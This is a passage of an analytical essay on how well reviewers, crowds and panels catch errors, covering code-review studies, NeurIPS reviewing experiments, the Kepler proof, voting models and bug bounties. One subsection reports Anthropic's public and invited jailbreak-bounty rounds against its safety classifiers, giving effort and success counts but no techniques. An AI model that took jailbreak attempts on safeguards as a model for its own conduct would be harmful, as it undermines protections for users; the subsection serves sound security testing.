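The researchers then told the volunteers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection, bringing the total to 65 out of 80. Several of them said they had been looking at the general quality of the code and had not thought about security. The warning helped much less with the unchecked quantity. Only 7 of the remaining 52 found it. Some of the other 45 had noticed an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted, and assumed it was the vulnerability.

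A reviewer can miss an error because she isn't looking for that kind, and a prompt or checklist may then help. But if she doesn't recognise the error when she sees it, telling her to look again does little. The Heartbleed bug, which both its author and his reviewer missed, also came from code that failed to check a number.

The volunteers in this experiment had no stake in the code, and people may be more careful with software they are responsible for. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examines real reviews of natural flaws in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system led by Google, where other developers must approve each change before it enters the code. The researchers collected 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw, from about 400,000 review requests. They also traced 239 flaws that developers repaired later to 374 reviews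 in which those flaws went unnoticed.

These numbers do not give a detection rate. The researchers collected the successes and failures separately, and flaws that nobody has found yet appear in neither group. But the two groups can be compared to see which kinds of flaw tend to get through:

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
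| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination of parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control of who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers were good at catching flaws they could recognise from a few lines of code, but bad at catching those that required running the program or understanding how distant parts of it work together. Unchecked input was again hard to spot. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers found successful reviews by searching for security keywords such as "race" and "overflow", which favours flaws that reviewers usually describe in those words. The choice of keywords seems unlikely to account for differences this large.

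A flaw was more likely to get through if the change affected many directories, and less likely if the review took longer or the reviewer had often reviewed the same file before. But people who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss flaws. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may be tired or rushed, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach the skills needed for security. The busiest reviewers may also get the most difficult changes. In Braz's experiment, however, people who reviewed code more frequently did better. Familiarity with the particular code seems to help, but neither study supports picking a reviewer just because she has approved many changes.

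### Two committees for the same paper

If each reviewer notices only some of the errors, the verdict on a paper should depend partly on who reviews it. NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, has tested this twice. Its committees choose which papers to accept, and in most areas of machine learning a conference paper counts as much as a journal article.

In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, divided their reviewers at random into two committees and had both judge the same 166 papers without knowing each other's decisions. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee accepted about 44 papers, so each rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted.

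Two committees accepting the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed about 39% of the time, and each would have accepted only about a quarter of the other's choices. The NeurIPS committees were therefore detecting real differences between papers, but which reviewers a paper happened to get still had a large influence.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process with other reviewers. Decisions were about as inconsistent as in the first experiment, even though the conference had grown from about 1,700 submissions to more than 9,000 and had to recruit many more reviewers.

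These experiments measure how far reviewers agree about what to accept, not how well they detect errors. Two referees can agree that a proof is correct and disagree about whether it is important. The conference also has room for only a fraction of the submissions, so many decisions concern papers of similar merit. When Cortes and Lawrence later counted citations to the 2014 papers, they found that higher review scores went with more citations among the rejected papers, most of which appeared elsewhere, but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

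The BMJ reviewers were also better at rejecting papers than at listing what was wrong with them. Reviewers need to find only one serious flaw to reject a paper, but they would have to find every one to certify that it is correct. An author who fixes the three flaws her referee noticed may still publish the other six.

### The referees of the Kepler proof

The BMJ reviewers were ordinary referees who spent just under two hours on a paper on average, and the journal had not picked them for their knowledge of the paper's particular subject. A hand-picked panel with years to spend might do much better. A journal once gave a mathematical proof to such a panel and asked for a guarantee that it was correct.

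In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of it by his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs, data and results. The journal *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of twelve referees under Gábor Fejes Tóth, a Hungarian specialist in the geometry of packings whose father had suggested a similar approach to the problem in the 1950s.

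The proof first reduces a question about infinitely many balls to one about small clusters. Hales defined a score for each possible cluster and showed that the conjecture follows if no cluster scores above a certain limit. The clusters can vary continuously, but he sorted them by which balls are close neighbours, and a computer listed about 5,000 patterns whose scores might exceed the limit. For each pattern, the computer then had to prove that the score stays within the limit. This required solving about 100,000 optimisation problems, each with many variables. An error in the list or in any of the bounds could cause the proof to miss a denser arrangement.

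The referees ran a seminar on the proof and worked on it for about four years. They checked many statements, some of which took weeks to understand, and each one turned out to be correct. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99% certain of the proof but could not certify it. Robert MacPherson, the editor, wrote to Hales that the referees would not be able to certify it later either, because they had "run out of energy". He called their effort unprecedented in his experience.

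The panel could follow the argument in the text, but it could not check all the computer calculations by hand. Running Hales's programs again would only have repeated any mistake in them. The referees could test parts of the proof and see whether the results fitted together, and every success made them more confident. But a sample can easily miss a rare error. If one of a proof's 1,000 steps is false and the referees check 300 at random without making a mistake, there is a 70% chance that they never look at the false step.

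Fejes Tóth compared his panel to referees in experimental science, who can only check whether a paper is consistent and cannot certify that the experiment was done correctly. He expected mathematicians to meet the same problem more often. The *Annals* published the main text of the proof in 2005 although the panel had not certified it, and another journal published a fuller version the next year.

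Hales started a project to write out the whole proof in a form that a computer could check step by step. In 2010, before it was finished, he and several colleagues published a list of errors in the original proof. The errors had remained after four years of review by twelve specialists, but all of them could be repaired. His team completed the computer-checked proof in 2014, confirming that the referees had been right about the theorem.

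## How much each extra reviewer adds

The BMJ's reviewers each found about 30% of the major errors in a paper, so an editor who wants to catch more of them can send the paper to several people. A simple model shows how much she gains. Suppose every reviewer has the same detection rate p for a given error, and they work independently, so that one reviewer's failure tells us nothing about another's. Each of them misses the error with probability 1 − p, and all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one finds it is

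P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3, one reviewer has a 30% chance of finding the error, two have a 51% chance, three have 66% and ten have 97%. The gains shrink because a new reviewer helps only if everyone before her missed the error. The second reviewer adds 21 percentage points and the tenth adds about one.

### Easy and hard errors

These figures are too optimistic if some errors are much harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding any given easy error and a 2% chance of finding any given hard one, and a paper has equal numbers of each. The average chance is 26%, and if every error had that chance of being found, ten reviewers would find 95% of them. Instead, they find 99.9% of the easy errors but only 18% of the hard ones, or 59% overall. Most of the extra effort goes into finding the same easy errors again. It would take 114 reviewers to find 95%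 of all the errors.

Almost all the errors that remain after ten reviews are hard to find. An eleventh reviewer would miss any given hard error 98% of the time, so if she finds nothing, that provides little reassurance.

Differences between reviewers can help, though. Suppose a paper has equal numbers of statistical and laboratory errors. Two generalists who each find 30% of both kinds will together find 51%. A statistician who finds 60% of the statistical errors and none of the others also finds 30% overall. Paired with a laboratory specialist who has the opposite strengths, she brings the total to 60%, while two such statisticians would find only 42%. This fits the evidence that manuscripts improve when a journal adds a statistician to its usual referees.

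### Experts and ordinary readers

The same formula can compare a panel with a crowd. Suppose an expert has a 20% chance of finding a particular hard error and an ordinary reader has a 1% chance. Five experts find it with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. A crowd of n readers does equally well if 0.99^n = 0.8^5, which gives

n = 5 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.99 ≈ 111

Here, one expert is as likely to catch the error as about 22 readers together. For an easier error, which an expert catches 60% of the time and a reader 30%, one expert is equivalent to fewer than three readers, and 13 readers match the panel. Crowds therefore compete best on errors that ordinary readers have a fair chance of noticing.

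All 111 readers must examine the relevant part of the work. If only one in twenty people who download a paper does so, the paper needs about 2,200 downloads. The number of people allowed to review is a poor guide to the number who do. In the software projects examined in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023), the most active 20% of reviewers did 80% of the reviews. If ordinary readers cannot find the error because they lack the training or the data, adding more of them does not help.

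### Shared blind spots

The model so far assumes that reviewers fail independently. But reviewers who learned the same faulty method will all accept a paper that uses it. An error that every member of a group misses for the same reason is a shared blind spot. If c is the probability that an error falls into the group's blind spot, and p is now the detection rate for the other errors, then

P(found) = (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

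If no reviewer can detect a fraction c of the errors, adding reviewers can't raise the share found above 1 − c. With a blind spot of 20%, even a million reviewers will find at most 80% of the errors.

The table gives the percentage of errors found in three invented cases. A single reviewer finds 26% in each of them.

| Reviewers | All errors equally hard (p = 0.26) | Half easy (0.5), half hard (0.02) | Blind spot of 20%, p = 0.325 otherwise |
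|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 2 | 45 | 39 | 44 |
| 3 | 59 | 47 | 55 |
| 5 | 78 | 53 | 69 |
| 10 | 95 | 59 | 78 |
| 100 | 100 | 93 | 80 |

With a blind spot, two referees find 44% of the errors instead of 45%, so an editor would hardly notice it. The difference is large with a hundred reviewers, because adding reviewers eventually uncovers the errors that are hard to find but not the ones in the blind spot.

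One reviewer from outside the group can add more than many extra members. In the last column, ninety more reviewers of the same kind raise the share of errors found from 78% to 80%. One outsider who also finds 26% of errors, but whose failures are unrelated to the group's, would raise it from 78% to 84%.

It is hard to tell from real reviews whether reviewers missed an error because they were blind to it or because it was hard to spot. In Chromium OS, Paul and colleagues found 13 reviews of code that failed to verify where its data came from, and the reviewers missed the flaw every time. In *A security perspective on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016) collected 71 reviews from the Chromium browser that raised a security flaw and 114 flaws that reviewers had missed. Seven of the missed flaws allowed command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's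 commands. None of the 71 reviews raised this type of flaw, although the researchers had searched the comments for both "command" and "injection". Reviewers may have been blind to such flaws, but with so few cases a low detection rate could produce the same result.

### Judging whether a claim is true

Only one reviewer needs to find an error. If a student notices that a formula lacks a square root, she can point to it, and the ninety-nine readers who missed it can see that she is right. Other questions can't be settled this way. Reviewers may all know the same facts about a drug trial and still disagree about whether the drug works. Someone then has to combine their opinions, and a natural way to do that is to take a vote.

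The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, analysed majority votes in 1785. His jury theorem applies when a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as voters are added (two at a time, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves both parts.

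With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p^3 + 3p^2(1 − p)

If three people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. With eleven such voters the figure is 75%, and with 101 it is 98%. A large group can therefore give a very reliable verdict even if each member is only slightly better than a coin toss.

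If p is below one half, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely. When each voter is right 40% of the time, three voters get a correct majority 35% of the time, eleven 25% and 101 only 2%. p can fall below one half when a question has a tempting wrong answer. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that we should consider the theorem's conclusion very unlikely to hold unless we have specific evidence that the voters are competent.

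Adding voters who are better than chance can still make a verdict less accurate. If an expert who is right 90% of the time and two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time have one vote each, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the colleagues can outvote her. But adding a weak reviewer never reduces the chance that someone finds an error, at least as long as somebody can sort good reports from bad ones. Open scrutiny can therefore accept reports from anyone when the task is to find errors, but letting anyone vote on a verdict requires more care.

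The size of the majority matters too. With 14 voters who are each right 70% of the time, and a coin toss to settle ties, the majority is right 93.8% of the time. That figure averages over every possible split. If the vote is 8 to 6, the majority has only an 84.5% chance of being right, according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). For a margin of d votes, the probability is

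P(right, given margin d) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

This formula doesn't include the total number of votes, so if both answers were equally likely to begin with, a vote of 101 to 99 is exactly as convincing as a vote of 2 to 0. A panel that publishes only its verdict leaves out the margin of the vote, which readers need to judge how convincing the verdict is.

### Voters who err together

Opinions are rarely independent. If γ is the correlation between any two votes, then n voters are worth about

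n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones, in the sense that the share of votes for each answer varies as much as it would in an independent group of that size. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. A panel of twelve, the number who refereed the Kepler proof, would be worth about six. The formula is only a rough guide to accuracy. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which reviews research on correlated votes, notes that groups with the same correlation between pairs can differ greatly in how often the majority is right.

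Correlated errors can greatly reduce the benefit of adding reviewers. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies correlations measured between AI models of different families to agents that are each right 80% of the time. Even an infinitely large committee of these agents, deciding by majority vote, would be wrong between about 4% and 18% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent.

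Reviewers can all make the same mistake even if they share no training or prejudice. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors who see the same evidence are not independent in the sense that Condorcet's theorem requires. Their votes depend on the truth only through that evidence, which is sometimes misleading. If the fertiliser in a field trial happened to be applied to the most fertile plots, a hundred competent reviewers of the data would all conclude that it works. Adding reviewers brings the group closer to the best reading of the data, but only a new trial could reveal that the data were misleading.

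Considering one problem at a time, with its misleading evidence held fixed, might restore independence, but the theorem also requires voters to be better than chance, and on a misleading problem most are probably worse. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a fundamental tension between the two conditions and doubt that huge groups are infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes other theorists' results in which a group of limited, possibly small, size does best.

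### What happens in real projects

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Linus's law on the Linux kernel in 2009. They found that files at least nine people had worked on were 16 times as likely as other files to contain a vulnerability. A year later they added two more projects, the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times more likely to contain a vulnerability. Meneely and Williams raise the possibility of "too many cooks in the kitchen" in the abstracts of both studies, which appear in *Publications*, a list of Meneely's work at the Rochester Institute of Technology.

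But they counted people who had changed the files, not people who had reviewed them, and each change is another opportunity to make a mistake. In his 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely reports that the vulnerable kernel files had been changed an average of 14.2 times in the 16 months he studied, compared with 4.0 times for the other files. Frequently changed files may also be more complicated or more attractive to attackers. Meneely suggests that there may be a "sweet spot" between too few developers and too many, but none of the studies he surveyed had looked for the lower limit.

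Meneely and seven colleagues examined reviewers directly in 2014, using 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities from the Chromium browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Developers probably invite more colleagues to review code that worries them, so this result doesn't mean that the reviewers did harm. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped review security fixes.

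Chromium asks for two reviewers, but di Biase and colleagues found that 39 of the 71 reviews that raised a security flaw (55%) had more than two. They call this initial evidence that additional reviewers help, but they did not report how many reviewers took part in the reviews that missed a flaw. If 55% of those reviews also had more than two reviewers, the extra people made no difference.

Their breakdown of who found the flaws is more informative. In 29 of the 39 larger reviews, one of the two main reviewers, who would have taken part anyway, raised the problem. Optional reviewers found seven flaws and security experts found three, so the additional people directly account for ten of the 71 finds, although their questions may have helped the main reviewers notice others. In the three cases with an expert, a reviewer had asked the expert to look for security problems, so the decision to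 add someone was partly a response to the code.

Paul and colleagues compared reviews that caught a flaw with those that missed one. After they allowed for other features of the review, such as the number of directories affected, the number of reviewers made no significant difference. Each additional reviewer multiplied the odds of catching the flaw by an estimated 1.04. Under the simple model, with independent reviewers and p = 0.3, moving from two reviewers to three would multiply the odds by about 1.8.

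The gap has several possible explanations. Difficult changes may attract more reviewers in ways the researchers could not fully allow for. The flaws may have been very hard for most of the available reviewers to spot, or the reviewers may have shared blind spots. Or reviewers may look less carefully when they know someone else is looking too.

### Do reviewers slacken?

Suppose a reviewer working alone has a 30% chance of finding an error. If a colleague joins her and both become less careful, the pair still does better than she did alone unless each person's chance falls by nearly half, to about 16%. A larger group can relax enough to do worse than one careful reviewer. If ten people each take a tenth of the care, and each person's chance falls proportionally, to 3%, the group has only a 26% chance of finding the error.

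Psychologists call a related phenomenon the bystander effect: people are less likely to act when a task belongs to a group than when it belongs to them personally. Meta tested for it in code review, where developers can ask a whole team to review a change without naming anyone, and each member may then assume that someone else will do it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes an experiment in spring 2023 with 12,500 code authors. Half had their changes handled as usual. For the other half, whenever an author had named only a team, the software also assigned one person, chosen at random from the three it ranked most suitable.

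Naming a specific reviewer reduced the time changes spent in review by 11.6%. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly, so the named reviewers probably started sooner rather than rushing or reading more carefully. One developer had worried that the assignments would take time away from other reviews, but reviews of changes that already had a named reviewer did not slow down.

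The experiment is good evidence that shared responsibility delays attention. It can't show whether people who share a review also miss more errors, because Meta measured time, not the number of errors found. On a company's internal system, someone has to approve a change before it goes in, so the main harm from waiting for a colleague to act is delay. No one has to check a paper after it is published, so if every reader leaves the checking to others, it may never happen.

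## Small panels and large crowds compared

Hardly anyone has given the same work to a small panel and a large crowd and counted the errors each found. The closest studies come from security testing, where people search for flaws, and from science, where they mostly judge whether a claim is credible.

### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, an organisation pays outsiders for each valid error they report. Many organisations run theirs through HackerOne, a company that handles the reports and payments. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, collected the rewards from 35 public programmes there and compared the number of bug hunters in each programme with the number of valid finds. If h is the number of hunters and B the number of finds, then roughly

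B ∝ h^1.10

A programme with ten times as many hunters therefore had about 12.6 times as many finds, or 26% more per hunter. This is surprising because each additional independent reviewer searching the same work should add less than the one before.

Maillart and colleagues think that each person has a particular mix of skills and habits of mind, finds the bugs that suit it, and then struggles to find more. On their fitted curve, a hunter is only 28% as likely to find a second bug in a programme as a first, and about 1% as likely to find a tenth. Later finds pay more, but not enough to make up for the lower odds. Across all programmes combined, a tenth find is about 9% as likely as a first, so hunters do better to switch programmes than to stay with one. The researchers advise organisations to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping hunters who have already done well. They also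 criticise Uber for using its bounty programme to select a few experts to hire, since hunters who don't expect a job offer may lose interest.

A company can't use the exponent to predict how much it would gain by doubling its own crowd, because the exponent comes from comparing different programmes. A famous company with a huge website probably has more flaws to find, and it also attracts more hunters because a find there earns more prestige. Consistent with this, organisations with more web traffic received more reports. The researchers also worked from records of rewards, so people who searched and found nothing are probably missing from the count. If so, every hunter in the data has at least one find, and the number of finds could rise with the number of hunters even if thousands of others had found nothing.

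The crowd also loses interest. Across the 35 programmes, the number of bugs found each week fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the number of weeks since launch. It was at about 40% of its initial level by the tenth week and about 20% after a year. A few programmes didn't follow this pattern, including Twitter's, where the rate stayed almost constant. Some of the decline must come from the easy bugs running out, but hunters also leave for newer programmes. In the simplest of the researchers' models, each new programme launched in a month reduced reports to each existing one by about 1.2 that month. A company can't order outside hunters to keep checking old code, as it can its own security staff, so it has to give them a reason to return.

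*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compares security reports from outsiders and in-house teams. Of 25,358 valid reports on the Chromium browser from 2008 to 2022, 13,137 came from inside Google and 12,221 from outside. Of 6,066 valid reports on Firefox from 2012 to 2022, insiders sent 4,229 and outsiders 1,837. These totals don't show which group is better at finding flaws, because nobody knows how many hours either spent, and the internal reports include flaws that automated tools found.

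Google's own reports on Chromium most often concerned code that reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that keeps using memory after releasing it. Code reviewers on the related Chromium OS project also tended to miss flaws of this second kind. About 79% of outsiders' Chromium reports concerned the stable versions that ordinary people use, compared with 50% of internal reports. The outsiders were therefore searching differently from the staff, which is worth more than adding reviewers who look for the same things as the staff.

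Different people seldom reported the same flaw. In the stable versions, a second person independently reported only 8.6% of Chromium's flaws and 9.3% of Firefox's. New discoveries start to level off when newcomers mostly repeat earlier ones, and the hunters were far from that point. This may partly explain why the number of flaws found on HackerOne kept pace with the number of hunters. The true overlap is somewhat larger than these percentages, because nobody can rediscover a flaw once it is repaired, and a duplicate report usually earns nothing.

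A crowd can find many flaws without finding the most important ones. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws that attackers had actually exploited. All affected stable versions, and 71% were high-severity, compared with 45% of the flaws that outsiders reported. The sample is small, but it suggests that a crowd follows incentives that only partly match users' needs.

### Two rounds of attacks on an AI safeguard

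AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about making chemical weapons, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways around the refusals. Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The company was most worried about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to a range of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two rounds of attempts to find one, first by invitation and then in a public test in February 2025.

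| | Invited testers | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours of effort | over 3,000 | about 3,700 |
| Duration | two months | seven days |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

In the public test, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

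The invited testers and the public did not face the same task, so the results don't show that the public found what the invited testers had missed. The public had fewer questions to get through, and an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer counted, which Anthropic says made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The classifiers had probably changed as well. The prototype that the invited testers attacked refused too many harmless questions, and Anthropic had revised it by the time of the public test.

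Luck could also explain the difference. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random, at a rate of one per 3,700 hours of effort, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3,000/3,700), or about 44%. A search of n hours would come up empty about 5% of the time even if the true rate were 3/n, so the rate for the invited testers could still have been as high as one success per 1,000 hours. Their failure was good evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but only weak evidence that none existed.

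This was really a comparison between two crowds, since even the smaller group had 183 testers. The public round had almost twice as many participants but only slightly more total hours of work, about 11 per person compared with at least 16 in the smaller group. It does illustrate that a crowd searching for a flaw depends little on its average member. More than 330 people failed to get through all eight questions, but their failures did not diminish the success of the one who found a universal method.

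Anthropic later built a new version of the safeguard. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the old rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a search of that length would still find none about 63% of the time, so this result alone can't show that the new version is better. Smaller successes are more frequent, so they give a clearer signal. One of the changes that led to the new version cut testers' successful attempts by more than half.

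### A hundred referees at once

*Synlett*, a journal of chemical synthesis, has tested crowd review on ordinary scientific manuscripts. Its editor-in-chief describes the trial in *Crowd-based peer review can be good and fast* (List, 2017). He and his assistant, Denis Höfler, recruited just over 100 qualified chemists, mostly on the advice of the journal's editorial board, and gave them access to a closed online forum. From May 2016, List and Höfler posted manuscripts there with the authors' consent and sent the same manuscripts to conventional referees.

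After ten manuscripts, List concluded that the crowd took days where ordinary referees took months, and that its comments were collectively more comprehensive. When the editors posted two manuscripts at once and allowed 72 hours for comments, they received dozens on each that they considered informative. The crowd paid at least as much attention as conventional referees to fine details, including material outside the main article. The editors had more to read, but List found a crowd report no harder to digest than three or four ordinary reviews.

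The trial was small, and the people who designed the scheme also judged its results. They planted no errors, so nobody can say what share of the mistakes either group caught. "More comprehensive" could mean that the crowd found more serious flaws or that it made more remarks about spelling and layout. Some of the gain in speed may come from the deadline, which an editor could also set for three referees.

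Still, *Synlett*'s crowd did comment, whereas nearly half of the manuscripts that *Nature* posted for public comment in 2006 received no comments. *Synlett*'s editors chose the referees, who had agreed to take part and heard from the journal whenever a manuscript arrived. The referees commented anonymously, on whichever papers they liked and at whatever length, but the editors knew who they were. List kept the public out because he believes that anonymous comments are more candid and that authors need to be able to revise in private. His crowd was a very large expert panel, so its success does not show that open scrutiny works.

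*Synlett* let authors opt in to the scheme from mid-2017 and made it the default in 2019. Van Gemmeren and List explain in *How and Why Crowd Reviewing Works* that editors may still send a paper to conventional referees if it is too specialised for the crowd. This exception makes sense because one specialist can be as good at finding hard-to-spot errors as a great many general readers.

Crowd members see one another's comments, so they can avoid repeating criticisms and can argue out disagreements, but their opinions are not independent. Van Gemmeren and List reply that members don't know who the others are, so they have no reason to defer to anyone, and that they often do disagree. Anonymity makes deference to rank less of a concern, but an anonymous comment can still sway the people who read it. This does little harm if the comment points to an error that others can check. But if ten people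 endorse an opinion they have just read, an editor should give this less weight than ten separate reports.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

To replicate a finding, researchers test it again on new data. They usually count the attempt as a success if the effect is statistically significant and in the same direction as before, so forecasters have a definite outcome to predict. Their forecasts also allow a comparison between experts and laypeople on a question of judgement that nobody can settle by pointing to a mathematical error.

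Many of these forecasts come from prediction markets. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if a finding replicates, so a price of 70 cents serves as a forecast of 70%. A trader who thinks the chance is higher can profit by buying. This pushes the price up, so confident people with money to stake have more influence than they would in a simple poll.

Across four projects with 103 published findings, expert prediction markets put the chance of replication on the right side of 50% for 73% of the findings. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) gives this figure in a review of earlier work that also includes some failures. In a project that applied established theories to new settings, expert surveys and markets were both right on only half of 22 tests. Cancer researchers with an average of about 90 papers each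 were right only 30% of the time about whether replications of five mouse studies would find a significant effect. None of the five studies replicated, and most of the researchers erred in the same direction, so asking more researchers would not have helped. Experts in the social sciences also tend to be too optimistic. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* puts their average belief about 10 percentage points above the actual rate of replication.

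In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a PhD in psychology predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate, and were right 59% of the time. When the researchers told participants how strong the original evidence was, accuracy rose to 67%. With this information, laypeople came fairly close to the accuracy of the expert markets, although on a different set of findings.

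The COVID-19 study compared beginners with more experienced judges on the same claims. The beginners were undergraduates, and the experienced judges were mostly graduate students and early-career researchers. In small groups, they estimated the chance that a claim would replicate, read one another's reasons, discussed them and estimated again. Other researchers tried to replicate 29 of the claims with large enough samples, and 19 held up. After discussion, the beginners' groups were right 66% of the time and the experienced groups 64%. A separate team ran a survey and a market on the same claims. The survey scored 72% and the market 69%.

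None of these scores is impressive. Someone who predicted that all 29 claims would replicate would have been right 66% of the time. The team calculated the market's opening prices from the original p-values alone (a standard measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no effect), and those prices scored 76%. With only 29 claims, each one changes a score by more than three percentage points, so the study can't rank methods that are this close. It also can't rule out that subject specialists would do better, because the experienced participants knew about research methods in general, not about specific topics such as Italian humour during lockdown.

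The largest project so far is SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues report forecasts for 3,000 papers, which they could check against 37 replications. Markets were right 68% to 76% of the time, depending on how the forecasts were scored, with a median of 73%. Discussion groups were right 59% to 78% of the time across the same scoring methods, with a median of 68%. The difference between the medians is about two papers. The Center for Open Science's announcement, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gives the higher figures of 76% and 78%, which come from the most favourable way of scoring each method.

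A formula may again do about as well as a crowd. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) uses 70 studies to compare prediction markets with a probability calculated from the original statistics. Both predicted the outcomes well, but the markets were too optimistic. Much of the information useful for these forecasts seems to be in the published numbers, even though traders may also know a great deal about the authors and the field.

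### Averaging a few good judges

An editor or a company seeking opinions could ask everyone, trust the single best judge, or average the opinions of a few good judges. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The wisdom of select crowds*, studied the last option, which they call a select crowd. This means ranking people by some sign of ability, such as accuracy on recent questions, and averaging the estimates of the top few, for example five.

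An invented example shows when this works. Suppose that a hundred ordinary judges estimate a quantity, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10, and that five good judges have a typical error of 5. If r is the correlation between any two judges' errors, the average of n judges with typical error s has a typical error of

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If all errors are independent (r = 0), the hundred have a typical error of 1.0 and the five have one of 2.2, so the large crowd is more accurate despite its weaker members. If the correlation is 0.3 in both groups, the typical errors are 5.5 for the hundred and 3.3 for the five. The five are more accurate once the correlation exceeds about 0.05, because averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. Their average is also more accurate than any single member's estimate, which has a typical error of 5.

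This assumes that the five are better judges than the rest. If the ranking is worthless and they are ordinary judges, their typical error at a correlation of 0.3 is 6.6, which is larger than the error from asking everyone. The increase is modest, though, and much smaller than the increase from relying on one ordinary judge, whose typical error is 10. A handful of judges is therefore a fairly safe choice when the signs of ability are informative but unreliable.

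Credentials seem to be poor signs of ability. In the COVID-19 study, neither experience with research on research nor scores on a statistics quiz reliably predicted who would forecast well. Among medical referees, academic rank and formal training also failed to predict good reviews. Performance may be a better guide. The team that ran the market also ranked its survey participants by a method that estimates accuracy from other people's answers, before anyone knows the outcomes. The five highest-ranked forecasters for each claim scored 76%, compared with 72% for the whole survey. The difference is in the direction Mannes and colleagues would expect, but it amounts to one claim out of 29.

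A search for flaws doesn't require anyone to identify skilled people beforehand, because a bug hunter who submits a working attack has proved her skill on that occasion, even if she has no credentials. A judgement about whether a finding is true does not come with such proof, so choosing a select crowd requires a record of past judgements that later events have shown to be right or wrong.

Such track records take a long time to build. Suppose one forecaster is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and their errors are independent. After each has judged 29 findings, the better forecaster has only about a 75% chance of having the higher score. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 130 findings. SCORE needed hundreds of researchers and several years to attempt replications of 164 papers, and 49% of them succeeded.

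## Sorting reports and correcting the record

However many people search for errors, a few usually decide which reports are correct and what to do about them. Somebody on the receiving end has to run a bug hunter's attack before it proves the hunter's skill, and an editor has to read the student's letter about the missing square root and decide whether she is right. Anyone may report a security flaw in curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, but according to curl's disclosure policy the reports reach "a handful of selected and trusted people". If more people send reports and this group doesn't grow, each member has more to read.

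### The cost of sorting

Suppose a project receives 200 reports, 5% of them are valid, and an expert needs two hours to assess each one. Experts would spend 400 hours to find 10 real errors, or 40 hours per error. In general, if each report takes h hours to assess and a share v of the reports is valid, experts spend an average of h/v hours per real error. If 15% of the reports were valid, that would be about 13 hours.

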